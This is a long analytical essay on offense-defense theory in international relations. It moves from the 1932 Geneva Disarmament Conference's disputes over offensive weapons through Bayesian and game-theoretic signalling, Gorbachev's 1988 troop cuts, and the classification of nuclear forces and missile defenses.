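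The delegations split further over tanks. Many wanted to ban all tanks because they made surprise attacks much more dangerous. Another large group objected only to tanks above 20 or 25 tons, which could crush obstacles and cross wide trenches. France, whose heaviest tank, the Char 2C, weighed about 69 tons, would concede only that tanks of at least 70 tons could attack permanent fortifications.

France had an argument for its position. A defender can place anti-tank guns in a prepared position fairly easily, but an attacker has trouble bringing them forward. Advancing troops are therefore more exposed to enemy tanks than dug-in troops are. A very heavy tank could also serve as a movable fort to plug a gap in the line. If so, a weight limit would ban some of the most defensive tanks and permit the fast, light ones that an invader could use for a surprise attack.

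The delegations could not agree on a common text for any type of ship. The table shows how much their positions on the main weapons differed.

| Weapon | Broadest view of what is offensive | Intermediate view | Narrowest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile guns | Above about 100 mm | Above 155 or 220 mm | About 250 mm and above |
| Tanks | All | Above 20 to 25 tons | 70 tons and above (France) |
| Battleships | All (Italy, China) | Above a certain size (17 delegations) | None (United States, Britain, Japan, Australia) |
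| Aircraft carriers | All (Japan and 15 others) | Depends on the aircraft carried (Britain) | None (United States) |
| Fortresses | Those near a frontier with guns that reach across it (Germany) | | None, unless their guns reach across the frontier (Belgium) |

Many countries took positions that suited their own arsenals. The three largest battleship navies thought battleships harmless. Germany drew the line at 10,000 tons and 11-inch guns, limits that its new "pocket battleships" officially just met. According to Time magazine, the French delegate Charles Dumont called the pocket battleship "definitely offensive", and Germany's Baron von Rheinbaben asked him about the blockade of German ports by big ships in the World War. Dumont brought up the invasions of France in 1870 and 1914, and Rheinbaben suggested going back to Napoleon. Britain, which depended on merchant shipping, wanted to abolish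 submarines.

Japan was an exception because it classed aircraft carriers among the most offensive weapons even though it owned some. Its delegates argued that carriers suited surprise attacks, and Japan used them for one at Pearl Harbor nine years later. The delegates also argued that aircraft based on shore could defend a coast more cheaply. Their case was good, though it also served Japan's interests, since Japan had reason to fear American carriers crossing the Pacific.

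The Soviet delegation complained that the Land Commission had buried its task under technical arguments. The delegation did not blame the experts, who it said were "only expressing the ideas and wishes of their respective delegations." The Soviets had interests of their own, but their remark about the experts is consistent with the record.

### Why the conference failed

In June 1932 President Herbert Hoover tried to get around the problem of defining offensive weapons. He proposed cutting the world's arms by nearly a third and abolishing all tanks, bombers, large mobile guns and chemical weapons. His plan would have let states build any fixed fortifications they liked, because he wanted to make defense relatively stronger by weakening attack. The United States offered to give up more than 1,000 heavy guns, about 900 tanks and 300 bombers, and to scrap over 300,000 tons of ships.

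Britain welcomed the principle but asked for exceptions. It would ban tanks above 20 tons but not lighter ones, which made up for its small army. It would ban bombing from the air, "save within limits" set by a convention, and it noted that it relied on aircraft to police undeveloped regions. In July the delegates resolved that "a primary objective shall be to reduce the means of attack." They agreed to limit the weight of tanks and the caliber of guns but did not specify the limits.

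The figures were hard to settle because the Treaty of Versailles had already forbidden Germany tanks, heavy guns, submarines and military aircraft. In June the German delegation proposed banning nearly the same list for everyone, along with fortresses within 15 kilometers of a frontier. Such a ban would have removed much of France's military lead while barely affecting Germany. Both governments therefore had a strong interest in how the experts defined an offensive weapon, whatever the merits of the definition.

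France wanted guarantees against Germany before it gave up this lead. According to EBSCO's *Geneva Disarmament Conference*, an encyclopedia article, it sought British and American commitments to defend Europe, while Britain wanted France to disarm and the United States to make the commitment. The Americans hesitated even to accept permanent verification. The complete draft treaty that Britain offered in March 1933 put security first. Under the opening articles of the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933), any war that broke the Pact of Paris, the 1928 treaty renouncing war, would have been a matter of interest to every party. Hitler took Germany out of the conference that October. In June 1934 the remaining delegates passed a resolution, printed in Hansard (1934), that still referred to "arriving at a general convention", but they never agreed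 on one.

The conference shows that governments will dispute a classification when it decides who has to disarm. It does not show that weapons cannot be classified, since all the delegations agreed about the heaviest mobile guns, though no ban on those guns followed either. The experts also found practical difficulties that would have remained even among friendly governments. They could not precisely distinguish a tank from an armored car on technical grounds. They estimated that a well-prepared industrial country could start turning ordinary vehicles into tanks within three weeks, and Poland wanted any ban on tanks to cover the conversion of farm tractors. Fixed fortress guns, which Hoover's plan would have allowed, could become mobile within hours if the mounts were ready.

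### Egypt's missiles, Germany's forts and France's tanks

Three cases from wars and war preparations show how a weapon can serve both attack and defense. In October 1973 the Egyptian army crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai, which Israel had captured in 1967. Israel had the stronger air force, so Egypt covered the crossing with a dense belt of Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles. The missiles were defensive in that they could hit only planes that came within range, but, as Jervis notes, Egypt could not have attacked without them.

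The missiles also limited the attack. Egyptian troops did well while the missiles covered them, but when they advanced beyond that cover on October 14, they lost some 250 tanks in a day. An air defense's range and its ability to move forward therefore matter a great deal to a neighbor. Even observers who knew Egypt's exact plan might have disagreed about whether to call it aggression, because Egypt was trying to recover its own land.

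Some analysts first drew the opposite lesson from the same war. Cheap missiles had destroyed so many tanks and aircraft that defense seemed to have regained the advantage, and a state that only wanted protection could apparently buy $20,000 missiles instead of $500,000 tanks. Jervis reports that closer study cast doubt on this conclusion and made any firm judgment impossible. The missiles had helped Egypt both to attack and to hold what it had taken.

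Germany's western fortifications present a different difficulty, because the states with most to fear from them lay to the east. France had promised to help Poland and Czechoslovakia, but it could do little to keep those promises if its army could not enter Germany. In 1936, Germany's Foreign Minister expected the fortifications to change the policies of Central Europe.

The forts were only part of the reason the Allies did not attack Germany from the west. In September 1939 most of the German army was in Poland, and Jervis thinks an attack could perhaps have succeeded. The Allies never seriously considered one, because the First World War had convinced them that attackers suffered ruinous losses. Three months into the war the French Prime Minister was still describing a deadlock in which neither side could risk moving. A weaker line of forts might have deterred opponents who believed this.

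These forts could only stop an army, so nobody used them "both ways" in Madariaga's sense. Jervis compares such defenses to a bulletproof vest, which a criminal can wear as well as a policeman. An aggressor may want forts to hold one frontier while it attacks across another, to protect itself while it builds an offensive force, or to fall back on if the war goes badly. Neighboring states can correctly classify a fort as defensive and still not know which of these purposes it serves.

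Tanks are the strongest case for Madariaga, because the same machine can both attack and defend. German tanks led the breakthrough in the Ardennes in May 1940. France had roughly as many tanks but had scattered many of them along its front. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Jervis quotes, thought that a properly concentrated armored reserve could have cut off the German advance and turned it into a disaster. French delegates had described this use of tanks at Geneva in 1932.

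Even so, only Germany would have needed tanks if the other side had had none, so banning tanks on both sides would have hurt the attacker more. The Naval Commission at Geneva had sought a test of this kind when it asked which weapons were most likely to bring an aggressor rapid success, "without prejudice to their defensive purposes". With this wording, the commission allowed that a weapon may be useful to both sides and asked only what it does for the aggressor.

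### The later critics

Scholars revived Madariaga's objection after Jervis and others built a theory on the difference between offense and defense. Lynn-Jones lists the usual criticisms of that theory. One is that nobody can classify weapons as offensive or defensive. Another is that leaders misjudge the offense-defense balance, so the actual balance cannot explain what they do. A third is that strategy, policy and other factors matter more than the weapons.

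Jack Levy found in 1984 that scholars had used the "offensive/defensive balance" to mean several things, including the ease of taking territory, the characteristics of weapons and the advantage of striking first. A claim that holds for one meaning may be false for another. Whole periods of history are also hard to classify as favoring offense or defense. Jervis quotes the political scientist Quincy Wright, who thought that heavy mobile artillery gave the offense an advantage in the 19th century, but points out that the American Civil War falls in the middle of this period.

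In *Conventional Deterrence* (1983), John Mearsheimer argued that a government deciding whether to attack cares less about types of weapon than about whether it has a strategy for winning quickly. The same tanks can support a slow war of attrition, which a government will usually avoid, or a blitzkrieg, which may tempt it. This fits the events of 1940, when both sides had tanks but only Germany had a plan that made full use of them. Colin Gray went further in *Weapons Don't Make War* (1993), arguing that weapons take their offensive or defensive character from the policy and strategy they serve. The French Foreign Minister had said something similar in 1932. On this view, observers cannot infer a state's intentions from its weapons, because they would need to know the intentions to classify the weapons.

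Keir Lieber made the argument about perception in 2000, in a study of railroads, modern artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons. He found that the supposed effect of these technologies on the offense-defense balance did not predict the results of wars well, and that leaders' beliefs about the balance influenced their decisions less than the theory requires. There was little agreement about the balance in the interwar years. American delegates at Geneva maintained that tanks and heavy mobile guns had made the offense dominant again. Few others accepted this, and Jervis suspects that the Americans may not have believed it themselves, but it turned out to be largely right in 1940.

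Widespread error of this kind is a problem for a theory that predicts behavior from the true offense-defense balance. It is less damaging to one that predicts behavior from beliefs about the balance, which is how Jervis and Van Evera explain 1914. Lieber's second finding is more serious because it applies to both versions. Lynn-Jones's list also includes the point that states can try to change the balance. Germany wanted to overturn the settlement of 1919, so it looked for a way around the defensive stalemate, and its aims helped produce the balance of 1940.

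### What the replies can save

Lynn-Jones answered the classification argument in 1995, as did Glaser and Kaufmann in 1998 when they proposed their cost ratio. They replied that the theory requires only an estimate of how much a weapon or technology adds to attack compared with defense, so nobody has to classify each weapon as offensive or defensive. Suppose an attacker had to spend $3 to overcome every $1 of defense before the tank, but only $2 after both sides had bought all the tanks they wanted. The tank would have shifted the balance toward the offense, even if the defender's tanks had also destroyed many of the attacker's.

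This is a good defense of the offense-defense balance but a weaker defense of distinguishability. In a world with only one weapon, which every army needed both to attack and to defend, conquest could still be easier or harder depending on the terrain or the quality of the weapon, so the balance would vary. But greedy and security-seeking states would have identical arsenals, and neither could prove its aims by what it bought. So even if the critics are wrong about the balance, they can still be right that a state's arms are little evidence of its aims.

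The same reasoning can apply to distinguishability if weapons differ by degree. Suppose $1 billion spent on forts adds 30 units of defense and 2 of attack, while the same sum spent on tanks adds 20 units of defense and 30 of attack. A state that wants 60 more units of defense can spend $2 billion on forts, which adds 4 units of attack, or $3 billion on tanks, which adds 90. If it chooses tanks, a neighbor has good reason to ask why. Simon's point holds here because the two purchases are easy to tell apart, even though each adds to both defense and attack.

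The Egyptian case shows a limit of this arithmetic, which assumes that a weapon contributes the same amount whatever else its owner has. Anti-aircraft missiles might add nothing to the offensive power of a state with a small army, but a great deal to that of a state whose armored divisions had stayed at home for fear of enemy aircraft. How much a weapon adds depends on the rest of the force and on the war plan, which a neighbor may not be able to see. Some modern systems, such as missile interceptors that can also hit satellites, are ambiguous even on their own.

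David Blagden takes a middle position. He accepts that technology and geography affect how easy conquest is, and therefore how likely conflict is. But he does not think states can escape the security dilemma by relying on forces that others will recognize as defensive. The cases of Germany in 1936 and Egypt in 1973 support his view. Both countries acquired something that would pass as defensive on inspection and used it to make an attack possible.

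His conclusion seems too strong for states that have little besides defenses. The Belgian delegation at Geneva argued that an invasion depends on the field army and that forts contribute almost nothing to it. A country with purely defensive aims would therefore spend a larger share of its resources on forts, while an aggressor would keep nearly everything for its field army. Because this test is applied to the whole force, a state with strong forts and a small army would have passed, but Germany's intentions would have been in doubt because it was building up both forts and a field army. The test's weakness is that most great powers build both, often for the reasons Jervis gives to explain why a security-seeking state may want offensive arms.

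Madariaga's version of the objection is therefore too broad. Some weapons can stop an army but cannot be used to invade, and others help an attacker much more than a defender. But a weapon that can only defend may still make an attack possible by protecting the attacking forces or the country that sends them. This narrower version of the objection is harder to answer. To judge such a weapon, a rival has to know what else its owner has and where the owner might use it.

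## What a rival can infer from a defensive build-up

Germany's eastern neighbors could see in the late 1930s that its western forts were defensive, but they needed to know whether the forts were evidence that Germany was greedy. That depends on how often greedy and security-seeking states would each build forts. If both would build them equally often, a neighbor who sees forts learns nothing about their owner's aims, even though the forts cannot be used to attack anyone.

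Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is greedy, and the rival then builds a large defensive system. Of 100 such rivals, 30 would be greedy and 70 security-seeking. If 80 percent of the greedy states and 70 percent of the security seekers build the system, the builders are 24 greedy states and 49 security seekers. The chance that a given builder is greedy is 24 in 73, or about 33 percent, so the government should raise its estimate only slightly. The table adds two other cases.

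| What the rival does | Greedy states that would do it | Security-seeking states that would do it | Chance that the rival is greedy (30% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a system that most states want | 80% | 70% | 33% |
| Builds a system that few security seekers want | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| Adopts a defense-only posture | 10% | 80% | 5% |

The general rule, named after the 18th-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is

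odds after = odds before × (rate among greedy states ÷ rate among security-seeking states).

The odds start at 30 to 70, and the three cases multiply them by 8/7, 8 and 1/8. Being able to tell defensive systems from offensive ones matters as evidence only if it moves this multiplier away from one. Purely defensive equipment can still leave the multiplier close to one, as a bulletproof vest does.

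Greedy states behave identically in the first two rows, so the difference between 33 and 77 percent comes entirely from what the observer thinks a peaceful state would do. Senator Connally was in effect using the second row, because he thought only an aggressor had cause to fear the North Atlantic alliance. The first row applies if the observer thinks peaceful states might fear it too.

### How reasonable governments can frighten each other

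Jervis wrote that states often cannot infer motives from military forces and therefore tend to assume the worst. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Charles Glaser (1997) objected that being unable to infer motives is no reason to assume the worst. If a rival's arms reveal nothing about its motives, a government that thought there was a 30 percent chance the rival was greedy should keep that estimate. Glaser also thought that assuming the worst leads to overly provocative policies.

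Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, had just offered a better explanation. A government that sees its rival arm has to consider what the rival believes. Arming is natural if the rival is afraid, but looks greedy if the rival already knows it is safe. Suppose that security-seeking states build a system 70 percent of the time when they feel threatened and 10 percent of the time when they feel safe. A government that thinks its rival is equally likely to feel either way should expect a security seeker to build 40 percent of the time. If the rival does build, the government's estimate of the chance that it is greedy rises from 30 to 46 percent. Two harmless states can therefore become more suspicious of each other without either reasoning badly. Glaser notes that this requires only that the government think its rival might feel safe.

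*Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (Glaser 1992) distinguishes offensive forces that a state needs for its own protection from those it does not need. Observers are more likely to draw unfavorable conclusions about the state from the unneeded forces. But a government may have innocent reasons for buying them, such as to trade them away in arms negotiations or because domestic politics favors them. To interpret a build-up, a rival therefore has to understand the state's geography, alliances and domestic politics.

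Glaser also pointed out that a state can be both greedy and afraid. The spiral and deterrence models both overlook this type, which may attack a state that looks either weak or threatening. Defenses that protect without threatening would be the natural response to such a state, but also to several other types, so a rival who sees them cannot tell which type the builder thinks it faces.

### Signals that cost something

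A government that wants to be believed can do something that a greedy state would find too expensive or risky. Jervis laid the groundwork for this idea in 1970 by distinguishing signals from indices. A signal depends on a shared understanding of its meaning, and honest and dishonest governments can both send one. An index is something observers believe to be tied to a state's real capabilities or intentions. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo explain the distinction in the roundtable that Gavin opens in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, and they credit Jervis and Thomas Schelling with seeing early that a signal must involve some sacrifice to be credible.

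Words alone achieve little. Talmadge, Michelini and Narang (2024) concluded in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* that adversaries believe a state's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first only when relations are already fairly good or when the state's forces could not strike first anyway.

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd modeled reassurance as a game with two rounds. Each side knows its own type but not the other's, and in each round both choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or compete. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, use these payoffs:

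| | Both cooperate | Exploits the other | Both compete | Cooperates and is exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking state | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Greedy state | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The first-round payoffs are these numbers multiplied by α, which measures how much is at stake in that round compared with the next. Suppose each side believes there is a one-in-three chance that the other is a security seeker, and will cooperate in the second round only with a state that cooperated in the first.

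A greedy state that pretends to be peaceful in the first round gives up α points, whatever the other side does. In return, it has a one-in-three chance of gaining 2 points by exploiting a trusting partner in the second round, so pretending is worthwhile only if α is below 2/3. A security-seeking state that cooperates in the first round gains α points if the other side is peaceful and loses α if it is greedy. Since the other side has a one-in-three chance of being peaceful, the state expects to lose α/3. It also has a one-in-three chance of gaining 2 points from later cooperation, so the risk is worth taking if α is below 2. When α is between 2/3 and 2, security seekers cooperate and greedy states do not, so one cooperative move reveals that a state is a security seeker.

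Kydd showed that such a range exists however little the two sides trust each other, because both types lose equally from being exploited, but only the greedy type gives up something it wants by cooperating. Less trust requires smaller first steps and also narrows the range. If trust is 10 percent instead of one third, the first round has to be worth between 20 and 25 percent of the second. A government would have to stay within that range without knowing exactly what its rival has to gain.

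Yoder and Haynes tested the model at Purdue University on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, in 18 sessions that yielded 8,046 observations. The experimenters paired players randomly and privately told each one which type to be. They varied the chance that a partner was peaceful between one third, one half and two thirds, and gave α six values from 0.2 to 2. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

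Cooperation was better evidence of a security seeker when the stakes were higher, which is the direction Kydd predicted. At the lowest stakes, it was weak evidence because security seekers made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves. Their share rose to nearly 85 percent at the highest stakes, but many security seekers no longer dared to cooperate. Pairs of security seekers did best at intermediate stakes.

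Even there they did much worse than the model predicts. Averaged over all levels of trust, both partners in a security-seeking pair cooperated in the second round just over 40 percent of the time at the best stakes. With high initial trust, this rose to 54 percent. When trust began at one third, such pairs failed 60 to 80 percent of the time even at intermediate stakes. Many players lost money through caution. In one high-trust condition, players who cooperated in the first round earned 91 cents on average, compared with 65 cents for those who competed.

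The overcautious players also judged their partners less accurately. When their partner cooperated, their trust rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for players who had cooperated themselves, and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the cooperators. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people rather than something the situation forces on everyone. Statesmen may behave differently from economics students playing for a dollar, though Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments on political elites and ordinary citizens and found in 2022 that scholars tend to exaggerate the gap between the two.

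Trust may not grow even when states interact repeatedly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyze a repeated security dilemma in which states gradually learn about each other, but which can also produce spirals, cycles and traps. States can get stuck, for example, when both have stopped taking risks. Neither then does anything that a greedy state would not do, so neither gives the other a reason to revise its opinion.

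### When reassurance leaves the sender exposed

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, accepts that states can reveal their motives by changing their forces but thinks this is usually risky, because a change large enough to convince a suspicious rival will often leave the state more vulnerable if the rival turns out to be greedy. Montgomery also disputes the common view that reassurance is easiest in Jervis's "doubly stable" world, where defensive forces can be told apart from offensive ones and defense has the advantage.

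If defense is very strong, attacking is not worthwhile, and greedy states will also buy defenses while they wait for a better opportunity. With the numbers from the table, if 70 percent of greedy states adopt a defense-only posture instead of 10 percent, an observer who sees this posture should lower the estimated chance that the state is greedy only from 30 to 27 percent. A security-seeking state would have to make a much larger concession, such as giving up some of its protection, to distinguish itself from greedy states.

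A strong offense creates the opposite problem. Perhaps only 10 percent of security seekers could then rely on defense alone, along with 1 percent of greedy states. An observer who saw a defense-only posture could be almost certain that the state was peaceful. But 90 percent of security seekers could not adopt that posture, so its absence would barely raise the observer's estimate that a state was greedy, to 32 percent. Montgomery concludes that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when the two kinds of force are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

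Montgomery's argument weakens Jervis's claim that security-seeking states will recognize one another in a doubly stable world. It does less damage to the claim that they will be safe there, because defense is strong enough that a state that wrongly trusts its neighbor has time to recover. The argument matters most when a state must decide how to treat a rival whose defenses might later shield an attack.

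### Gorbachev's cuts of December 1988

On December 7, 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that his country would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, without asking for anything in return. Across Europe, the Soviet Union would cut 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1991 and then disband. Units trained for assault landings and river crossings would also leave, and the divisions that remained in Eastern Europe would become "clearly defensive."

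Until then, Soviet forces in Europe had looked ready to invade. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, sees no reason to believe that Soviet leaders seriously contemplated an unprovoked attack, at least after 1950. They needed a large army to control Eastern Europe, but the army they had was larger than that task required and was organized for attack. Western leaders had to assume the worst, and the United States responded with more nuclear forces and more options for using them. According to Jervis, the Soviet posture survived because few civilian leaders knew much about it and because Leonid Brezhnev and his immediate successors avoided challenging the military. The offensive posture was optional, and it had the kind of domestic explanation that Glaser had warned observers to consider.

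The composition of the cuts was stronger evidence than their size. The Soviet economy was in trouble, and a greedy state short of money would also have dismissed soldiers and scrapped old tanks. It would have had less reason to withdraw its bridging and assault units, which cost little to keep and which an army needs to advance quickly across Germany's rivers. Foreign ideas may have helped shape the choice. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has argued that contacts between Soviet civilian reformers and West Europeans who favored purely defensive armies influenced Gorbachev's policy on conventional forces.

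The cuts put at risk the Soviet Union's hold on Eastern Europe, where most of the communist governments fell within thirteen months, but they did not leave Soviet territory open to invasion. By NATO's count, the Soviet Union and its allies had about 51,500 tanks in Europe to NATO's 16,400, and would still have had more than twice as many as NATO after the cuts. The Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear warheads, which made an attack on it close to suicidal. Montgomery, who uses Gorbachev's arms policies as one of three cases, is therefore right that reassuring a rival can lead to serious losses. But a state with a secure nuclear deterrent, which not every state has, can give up a good deal of conventional strength before its survival is in danger.

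Western governments drew different conclusions from the same announcement. West Germany hardened its opposition to modernizing NATO's short-range nuclear weapons, many of which would have exploded on German soil, and pressed Washington into a compromise. The new George H. W. Bush administration began a long policy review, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over. Washington canceled its planned short-range missile only in May 1990, after the Berlin Wall had fallen.

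Kydd treats the late 1980s as a successful case of reassurance through a series of costly signals. The outcome is consistent with this, but the December cuts were only one of those signals. The Soviet army was already leaving Afghanistan, and in the same speech Gorbachev called for taking ideology out of relations between states. In 1989 he refused to use force to save the allied governments, which meant giving up far more than he had by withdrawing six divisions.

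### Jervis on the Cold War

If the Cold War had been mainly a security dilemma, an earlier Soviet leader might have ended it with the same cuts. Jervis's 2001 article argues that it was not, though many scholars had assumed it was. The historian Gavin recalls reading the article three or four times before he understood this. When they first met, he asked Jervis what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not, and Jervis replied with questions.

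Jervis reasons that in a pure security dilemma, both sides would have been willing to accept the status quo, and fear of exploitation would have been the main obstacle to a settlement. He finds that the Soviet Union did not fit this description. Stalin took opportunities to expand where he thought the risks were low, and he needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home. Later leaders were more hopeful about peace but believed that history was moving toward communism and that they had a duty to help it along. When Kennedy proposed in 1961 that the two powers leave each other's vital interests alone, Khrushchev asked whether he meant that communism should exist only where it already did, and said that if so, conflict would be inevitable.

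The United States would gladly have frozen the status quo, but its leaders did not believe this was possible. They set out to reduce Soviet power for defensive reasons, and the effects were hard to tell from expansion. Jervis calls such a situation a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides may be willing to give up expansion in exchange for safety, but their beliefs, technology or events outside their control put mutual safety out of reach, so better signals would not be enough.

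Jervis makes exceptions for the nuclear arms race after the mid-1960s and for conventional forces in Europe. In both cases, leaders on each side feared falling behind more than they hoped for gain, and greater restraint could have left both sides safer. The Soviet Union could have reassured the West by adopting a defensive stance earlier, as Gorbachev saw. But Jervis thinks the Cold War could end only after more basic changes, including Gorbachev abandoning the idea that world politics was a class struggle.

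Jervis's evidence also shows that real governments are more complicated than the two types in the Bayesian example. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to press the Western powers over Berlin, and he cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany. An observer could classify him as greedy because he was pressing the West over Berlin, or as afraid because of his reasons for doing so.

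A rival can also easily misjudge how much risk a state thought it was taking, and an action shows willingness to run risks only to the extent that the state expected them. Stalin approved the North Korean invasion of 1950 because he was convinced that the United States would not fight, but Western leaders took the invasion as proof that he would run high risks to expand.

### Can a state know another's intentions?

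Offensive realists, who think the lack of a world government pushes great powers to seek as much power as they can, doubt that any of these signals can support trust. John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that weapons can be counted but intentions exist only in leaders' minds. Even a correct reading of those intentions may be out of date after the next election or coup. Sebastian Rosato developed the point in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), arguing that a government can almost never get direct access to its rivals' private thinking and that the indirect evidence, such as statements, arms and alliances, fits both good and bad intentions.

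Rosato and Mearsheimer have both restated their position this year. Rosato's *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026) argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. He bases this on the logic of the rival theories and on the historical record from 1871 to 1990, and concludes that offense-defense theory explains less. Mearsheimer's *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* describes competition among the great powers as endemic over the past 226 years.

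Glaser argues that uncertainty does not automatically favor competition, because a state that arms against a harmless rival may create an enemy. In *Fear Factor* (2024), he recalls his 1990s argument that cooperation and unilateral restraint can be a state's best options, and gives the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses as an example.

The two camps disagree more about how certain governments need to be than about whether they can be certain. In the Stag Hunt example, a state that would cease to exist if it disarmed alone had to be more than 90 percent sure that the other side would disarm too. If security seekers always disarm and greedy states never do, the initial estimate of a 30 percent chance that the rival is greedy makes the state only 70 percent sure, so it has to arm. After seeing the rival adopt a defense-only posture, it is 95 percent sure and can disarm.

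Mearsheimer points out that a rival's intentions can change. If there is a 10 percent chance that a peaceful rival will turn greedy before the state could rearm, the state's confidence that it is safe to cooperate drops from 95 percent to about 85, and it has to arm again. Glaser concedes that no signal can remove this risk. But a state that would survive being exploited needs to be only more than 50 percent sure, so at 85 percent it can safely cooperate. The skeptics are therefore more persuasive about dangers that a state could not survive and could not see coming than about ordinary rivalries, in which a state can watch its neighbor and respond in time.

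### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

All of this assumes that governments pay attention to the right evidence. Keren Yarhi-Milo tested this assumption in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), using interviews with former officials and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. She studied how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s, how the Carter administration judged the Soviet Union as détente collapsed, and how the Reagan administration judged it as the Cold War ended. In each case she asked whether officials based their conclusions on the adversary's military capabilities, military doctrine or costly actions, or attended selectively to other things.

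Leaders and intelligence agencies looked at different evidence. Leaders relied on vivid evidence, especially personal meetings, and on what their existing beliefs made seem important. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Jimmy Carter said the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything before it. Intelligence agencies concentrated on the adversary's military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to measure.

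Ronald Reagan's change of mind fits this pattern. In Moscow in May 1988, after several meetings with Gorbachev, he said that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. Gorbachev announced the troop cuts six months later, so they cannot explain Reagan's new opinion. The cuts mattered more to analysts who counted divisions and to the skeptical administration that followed. A defensive posture may therefore persuade a rival's intelligence service but have no effect on its president, who may be unconvinced or may have made up his mind long before.

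Three cases, all involving democracies judging dictatorships, cannot show how common this is, but experiments on decision-makers point the same way. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon found in 2018 that costly signals changed how members of Israel's parliament judged an adversary's resolve, or willingness to fight. How credible the members found the signals depended more on their general outlook on foreign policy than on their military or political experience. In an experiment published in October 2025, Carly Wayne, Mitsuru Mukaigawara and colleagues found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised them less when new information arrived. Resolve differs from greed, but if groups are equally slow to revise their views of a rival's aims, a cabinet that starts out suspicious will need more reassurance than Bayes' rule implies.

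### Seeing the situation from the other side

Butterfield's account of the security dilemma suggests that governments would do better if they could see themselves as their rivals see them. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Brutger and Quek used matched survey experiments in China and the United States to test whether this helps. They asked members of the public in each country to consider the other country, and prompted some of them to take its perspective.

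They found the pattern that Jervis's theory predicts in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective significantly changed respondents' policy preferences, but often toward escalation instead of cooperation. The effect depended on what respondents already believed. Someone who imagines a frightened rival will find its arms easier to excuse, as in the first row of the Bayesian table, while someone who imagines an ambitious rival may find the same arms more alarming.

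The effect of perspective-taking also depends on the setting. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* covers three waves of a survey experiment in which 6,292 respondents considered agreements with China or India on climate change or nuclear nonproliferation. Prompts to adopt the other country's viewpoint modestly increased support for cooperation, but only among people with weak party loyalties. A proposed agreement gives both countries something to gain, while a military build-up draws attention to what each could lose. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a review of behavioral research for American defense officials, Abbe (2026) also warns that perspective-taking carries its own risks in relations with China.

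## Why missile defense can count as offensive between nuclear powers

A fort that keeps an army out does not endanger the cities across the border, but a missile defense can. Neither of two large nuclear powers can keep the other's missiles out, so each is safe only because it could destroy the other even after a first strike, an attack meant to destroy its weapons before it can use them. Strategists call this ability to retaliate a second-strike capability. If one side finds a way to protect its cities from retaliation, the other loses what kept it safe, even though the new defense cannot hurt anyone directly.

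Jervis argues that once neither side can protect its civilians, missiles aimed at cities become defensive. Using them would bring such destructive retaliation that a state can credibly threaten to do so only if someone attacks it or its closest allies. Measures that protect a state's own people become offensive, whether they shoot down missiles, shelter the population or destroy the other side's missiles on the ground, because they would let the state attack, or threaten to, without fearing retaliation. Jervis calls this a "reversal of common sense." Between the wars, most statesmen thought that weapons that threatened civilians were offensive.

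Mutual vulnerability also has practical advantages that a shield would put at risk. When Jervis wrote, the United States spent less than 1 percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. Both sides could have a second-strike capability at the same time, and if one spent heavily to threaten the other's, the other could offset that by spending much less to protect its missiles.

### How Jervis sorts nuclear forces

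Jervis classifies a nuclear force by what it does to the other side's ability to retaliate.

| Force or measure | Effect | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines | Can retaliate, but cannot find other submarines | Defensive |
| Land-based missiles | Can retaliate or destroy missiles in their silos | Both |
| Anti-submarine forces | Can find and sink missile submarines | Offensive, with other uses |
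| Hardened silos, warning systems | Help the owner's missiles survive | Defensive |
| Interceptors around silos | Help the owner's missiles survive | Defensive |
| Interceptors around cities | Block retaliation | Mainly offensive |
| Shelters and other passive city defenses | Reduce the harm from retaliation | Mainly offensive |

One side could double its fleet of missile submarines without endangering the other side's fleet, so the other would have no military reason to respond. A buildup of land-based missiles is harder to interpret, because a frightened state might buy many as insurance, and so might a state planning to destroy its rival's silos.

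A state could give up anti-submarine forces to show that it did not want to disarm its rival. But it may need to study submarine hunting to learn whether its own submarines are safe, and it may need to sink submarines that attack shipping, as American planners expected to do in a long European war. Jervis thought a force could protect the sea lanes without threatening Soviet missile submarines, though it would be difficult to design.

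A rival can tell a defense of missile silos from a defense of cities only if the interceptors have a short range. The American Sprint missile of the 1960s could defend an area about 25 miles in radius, so Sprints beside a missile field in North Dakota could not have protected Chicago. The Spartan had a range of over 400 nautical miles, and about a dozen batteries could have given the whole country some protection.

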